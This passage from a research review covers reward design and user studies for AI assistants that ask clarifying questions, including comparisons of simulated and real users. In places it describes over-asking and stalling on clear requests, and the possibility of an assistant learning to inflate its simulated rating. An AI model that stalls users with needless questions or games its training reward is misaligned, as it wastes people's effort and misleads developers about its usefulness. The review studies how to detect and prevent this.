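1. Decide how many more right answers per 100 users would justify asking all 100 a question. If the answer is five, set $\lambda$ to 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1. For tasks where mistakes do more damage, raise the penalty for mistakes.

2. Measure $r$ with simulated users who are sometimes vague, mistaken or unable to answer, and include them in training. If accuracy barely rises after a question, improve the model's use of replies before changing the price.

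3. Before training, score a scripted policy that asks generic questions up to the limit and then answers. Compare it with the same model answering at once on clear requests. If the scripted policy earns more, the reward pays for stalling, and the developer should reduce the bonus or make the simulated user stricter.

4. Train at several prices, with more than one run at each, or train one model that reads the price. Plot the share of clear requests and the share of unclear requests on which the model asks against the price, and plot accuracy alongside them. Both shares should fall as the price rises, and the one for clear requests should reach a low level first. If the two fall together, the price is only changing how often the model asks, and the model needs better training in recognizing ambiguity. Choose a price where the gap is wide and accuracy is still high. The share for unclear requests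 is not enough by itself. Huang and colleagues' agent asked on 85.6% of vague instructions in one test and made the right decision on 84% of vague and clear ones together, but other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they decided correctly.

5. Raise the limit on questions and run the test again. If the model asks more questions without getting better results, it is stalling. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, tracks a forced terminal answer rate for this purpose. A high rate suggests that a model continues to ask after it has learned enough, or has trouble committing to an answer.

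6. Read a sample of the questions. Pu and colleagues provide a checklist that flags repeated questions, questions about details already in the request, and conversations with three or more questions that improved the result too little. These problems need different remedies, and a count of questions can't distinguish between them.

7. Repeat the plot on a kind of task that was not in training. COLLABLLM over-asked when it moved from coding to stories, whereas Li and colleagues' model, trained on company reports, asked about only 5.6% of trivia questions and too few of the ambiguous search questions. A price that works in one domain can therefore produce too many questions in the next or too few, and the developer may need to set it again for each.

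## Testing whether the training works with real people

A penalty per question set with simulated users suits real people only if their replies are about as useful as the simulated ones. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare simulated and real users directly.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in τ-Bench's 165 tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

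GPT-4o, a common choice of simulator, wrote quite differently from the participants:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent pointed out that a reservation was for a different trip. The participant kept replying "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

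The true gap may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role well, which would remove some careless users.

When a simulated user answers questions more completely than a person would, asking seems more useful than it is, and a model trained this way would ask real people too many questions. A simulated user that volunteers details causes the opposite bias, because it leaves less for a question to find out. This second bias is probably less common, since training environments for clarifying questions usually forbid simulated users from volunteering details.

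Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller average gap that varied with the task. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. Its success rate on these tasks averaged 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with participants in the United States. With real people, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, but 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs. Part of that last difference comes from how the tasks were chosen, since a task that fails five times may well succeed on the sixth try.

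The agent also succeeded more often with White speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, although only 22 people in the second group were that old. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those in simulation. A model trained only in simulation therefore gets less practice with users who misunderstand the task or follow it only partly.

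### Can a simulator learn to act like a person?

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8B on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's side. They argue that models trained as assistants play users badly because they have learned to be thorough and cooperative, and that the better a model is as an assistant, the worse it is at simulating users. Assistants prompted to play users also rarely end a conversation, whereas people often leave without comment. When UserLM-8B replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the user, GPT-4o's score as the assistant on coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

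A simulated user who describes the task badly can make the assistant fail, so a lower assistant score doesn't prove that the simulated user is more realistic. On τ-Bench, Zhou and colleagues gave UserLM-8B 62.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2. The best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8B included nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did. It had learned from short summaries of what users wanted, so τ-Bench's detailed instructions may not have suited it. Three other models trained to imitate people or play characters also scored below the best prompted models.

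Telling a model how people behave didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

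### Whether simulated users rank assistants correctly

An unrealistic simulator could still be useful if it ranked assistants correctly. The two τ-Bench studies can't show whether one does, because each tested people with only one agent. *SimulatorArena* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine assistants for maths tutoring or writing, then had GPT-4o simulate the same users.

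The plain simulator's messages averaged about 90 words in tutoring, compared with 15.5 for people. Dou and colleagues then gave the simulator a profile of each user, covering habits such as message length and how often the person asked for clarification. This raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing, where 1 means identical rankings. Each correlation is based on 27 average ratings, one for each assistant at each difficulty level in tutoring, or for each assistant and document type in writing.

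These figures may be too high, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the conversation that the simulation was supposed to reproduce. If a poor tutor left someone confused, the profile might describe that person as someone who often asks for explanations. On writing tasks, people rated all the assistants except the two weakest about equally, so a simulator could do fairly well just by recognizing those two.

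A correlation of 0.7 is enough to identify a clearly bad assistant but not to choose between two versions of a training reward. Also, none of the nine assistants had trained against the simulator. Such training might teach an assistant to raise its simulated rating without helping people.

### COLLABLLM with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues asked 201 crowd workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an anonymous assistant, which was COLLABLLM, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Llama with instructions to ask questions. Participants first made private notes by answering at least six questions about their plans. They then had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, rating it after every three. At the end, they rated the document and the whole conversation from 1 to 10.

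Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with COLLABLLM than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time with COLLABLLM than with the prompted model. Ratings of the untrained model fell from the sixth turn to the ninth, while ratings of the other two rose. One participant liked that COLLABLLM's questions made them think of new things, but another complained of having to repeat information to it. The prompted model drew a similar complaint, that it asked the same questions "over and over". Wu and colleagues don't report how many people made either complaint.

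The groups were fairly small. Among COLLABLLM's users, 56.9% rated their documents 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users. Those percentages are consistent with 33 of 58 people and 24 of 61. If the training had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about 5% of the time. The gap in the share of users who found the assistant highly engaging, 63.8% compared with 42.6%, is somewhat stronger evidence of an effect.

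The rule of eight exchanges favors an assistant that asks questions. If the untrained model writes a complete story in its first reply, the participant still has to think of seven more messages, which could explain why that model's ratings fell. Participants were also told to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. Outside the study, some people would paste in everything, which would make many questions unnecessary. The time savings also don't show how long people would have spent if they had been free to stop early.

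The main weakness of the baselines is that, unlike COLLABLLM, they were not trained on GPT-4o's replies. Comparing COLLABLLM with a Llama model trained on similar conversations selected by a next-turn reward would have shown how much looking ahead contributed. The baseline model's small size matters less, since people rated Llama 3.1 8B about as highly as GPT-4o in a similar writing task by Dou and colleagues.

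### Training an assistant to ask about a picture

Pranav M R and colleagues let participants stop whenever they liked. They had trained their assistant, Qwen3-8B, to recover details removed from image descriptions. It used separate prompts to ask a question, decide whether to ask another, and write the final description. In training, everything the model wrote in a conversation got the same credit, and the reward included no bonus or penalty for asking questions.

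The table shows the percentage of hidden details recovered in simulation. The untrained model's last two figures follow from the reported gains.

| Assistant | No questions | One question per detail | One per detail, user may leave | Assistant decides, user may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 | about 28 | about 13 |
| Trained with a patient user | 13.6 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
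| Trained with an impatient user | 18.2 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 57.7 |

Training had never let the assistants decide when to stop asking questions, and when they could decide, they stopped too early. When tested with a patient user, the assistant that had trained with one asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the other assistant asked 4.8 fewer. The untrained model rarely asked anything when it had the choice.

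### Why practice with impatient users didn't help

The reward counted every hidden detail equally, so the best approach with either kind of user was to draw out as many details as possible with each question. Patient users gave the model more practice at this, answering 7.28 questions per conversation in validation, compared with 4.75 for impatient users. The 3-point difference between the two trained assistants could also be chance, since each was trained only once.

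The simulated user was also much more patient than real people. With a limit of 15 questions, as in the human study, the patience formula predicts an average of 9.5 answers, and three or fewer in only 9% of conversations. Participants averaged 3.9 answers and gave three or fewer in at least half the rounds. A model trained with the simulated user can leave an important question until fifth and still usually get an answer, but most people would stop before seeing it.

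### Recreating photographs with 76 people

Because training with an impatient user brought no clear benefit, Pranav M R and colleagues tested only the assistant trained with a patient one. They registered their plan in advance but loosened one exclusion rule before the analysis, which affected three participants. They analyzed 456 rounds from 76 people. Each person tried to recreate six photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order. Participants wrote a request while looking at the photograph, then answered up to 15 questions and could stop at any point. The program generated one image at the end. The researchers told participants they would get a bonus for close matches.

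| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Tokens generated by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in similarity, description to description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, image to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

An embedding model turns each text or image into a list of numbers, and the program measures similarity by calculating how closely two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction. The gain is the improvement over the participant's original request, so each round includes its own comparison with asking no questions.

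The trained assistant's gains were about twice as large, but they don't show whether people would notice the difference between two images. One measure, the similarity between the final description and the photograph, fell after the conversation with either assistant, though less with the trained one.

The main analysis also adjusts for the number of questions people answered. This could bias the comparison because the assistant affects that number. People who answer four questions from the trained assistant may differ, for instance in patience, from those who answer four from the other assistant. However, the trained assistant also did better on all the similarity measures without the adjustment.

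Some of the time saved probably came from people waiting less for the model's replies. The untrained model generated 2,865 more tokens per round than the trained one, nearly all of them internal reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, that would account for 57 of the 94 seconds saved. People would welcome the shorter wait, but it doesn't come from better questions.

### Why people stopped sooner

Similarity was higher when participants had given fewer answers, which supports the suggestion by Pranav M R and colleagues that people stop once they feel they have said enough. Participants also expected a bonus for a close match, so they had a reason to continue if they thought something important was missing.

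But the trained assistant's questions may also have been more tiring to answer. They were about 21 words longer than the untrained assistant's, and users' answers were about 17 words longer. The trained assistant asked fewer yes/no questions and more open ones, such as what details the background should include. Someone who has just written a paragraph about the background may not want to write another about the lighting. The study didn't measure mental effort or satisfaction, so it can't show whether users felt relieved or tired.

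A follow-up study could ask people why they stopped. It could also give some participants shorter versions of the same questions, each about one detail. If those participants answered more questions and got better images, the long questions had probably been discouraging people from answering.

The task also made the questions unusually easy to answer, because participants could look at the target photograph throughout. Someone planning a picture for a birthday card may not know what belongs in the background and may want the assistant to decide. Similarity to one photograph would be a poor measure of success for that person, who might be happy with many different pictures or care only that a dog in the picture looks like theirs.

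### Designing a study to detect over-asking

Neither human study could measure how often the trained model asks unnecessary questions. The image assistant had to ask at every turn until the participant stopped it. COLLABLLM could choose when to ask, but its study had no set of requests clear enough to need no clarification, and no way to tell whether a particular question had helped.

A better study would use simple and complicated tasks that people actually want done. Before seeing the assistant, each participant would privately write down what the result must include. The researchers could then count an opening request as clear if it covered everything on that list. The study would pay participants a fixed amount per task, require no minimum number of messages, and provide a button for telling the assistant to stop asking questions and do the work.

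The most informative addition would be to block questions at random. Whenever the assistant is about to ask a question, the program flips a coin to decide whether to send it or make the assistant give its best answer instead. Either way, the participant can reply, correct mistakes and leave. The difference between the two groups shows how much asking helped real people, including in cases where correcting a wrong answer would have been just as quick. If blocking questions on clear requests saves time without making the results worse, the assistant asks too many questions.

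Researchers would need about 900 conversations with a question and 900 without, far more than either study had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. That is the smallest rise that would justify a penalty of 0.1 per question. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% would take about 200 of each. These counts apply to clear requests alone, because a large benefit on vague requests could hide a loss on clear ones if the two were pooled.

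The comparison should include the same base model trained on the same tasks with a next-turn reward, and a current leading model instructed to ask only when necessary. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Participants should vary in dialect and age, since an assistant may understand some people's answers less well and gain less from asking them.

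People and automatic checks can disagree about whether a conversation succeeded. In the τ-Bench study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can miss a wrong entry in a database, while the check can reject a solution that satisfies the customer. Researchers should therefore record both people's judgments and the check's results, and look closely at the cases where they disagree.

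Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the number of clarifying questions was too low, about right or too high, and how much effort it took to answer them. The same survey questions would suit this study, but the responses should be read alongside the results of blocking, because participants can't know what the assistant would have done without asking. They may rate a polite but useless question "about right", or find a question tedious even though it prevented a serious mistake.
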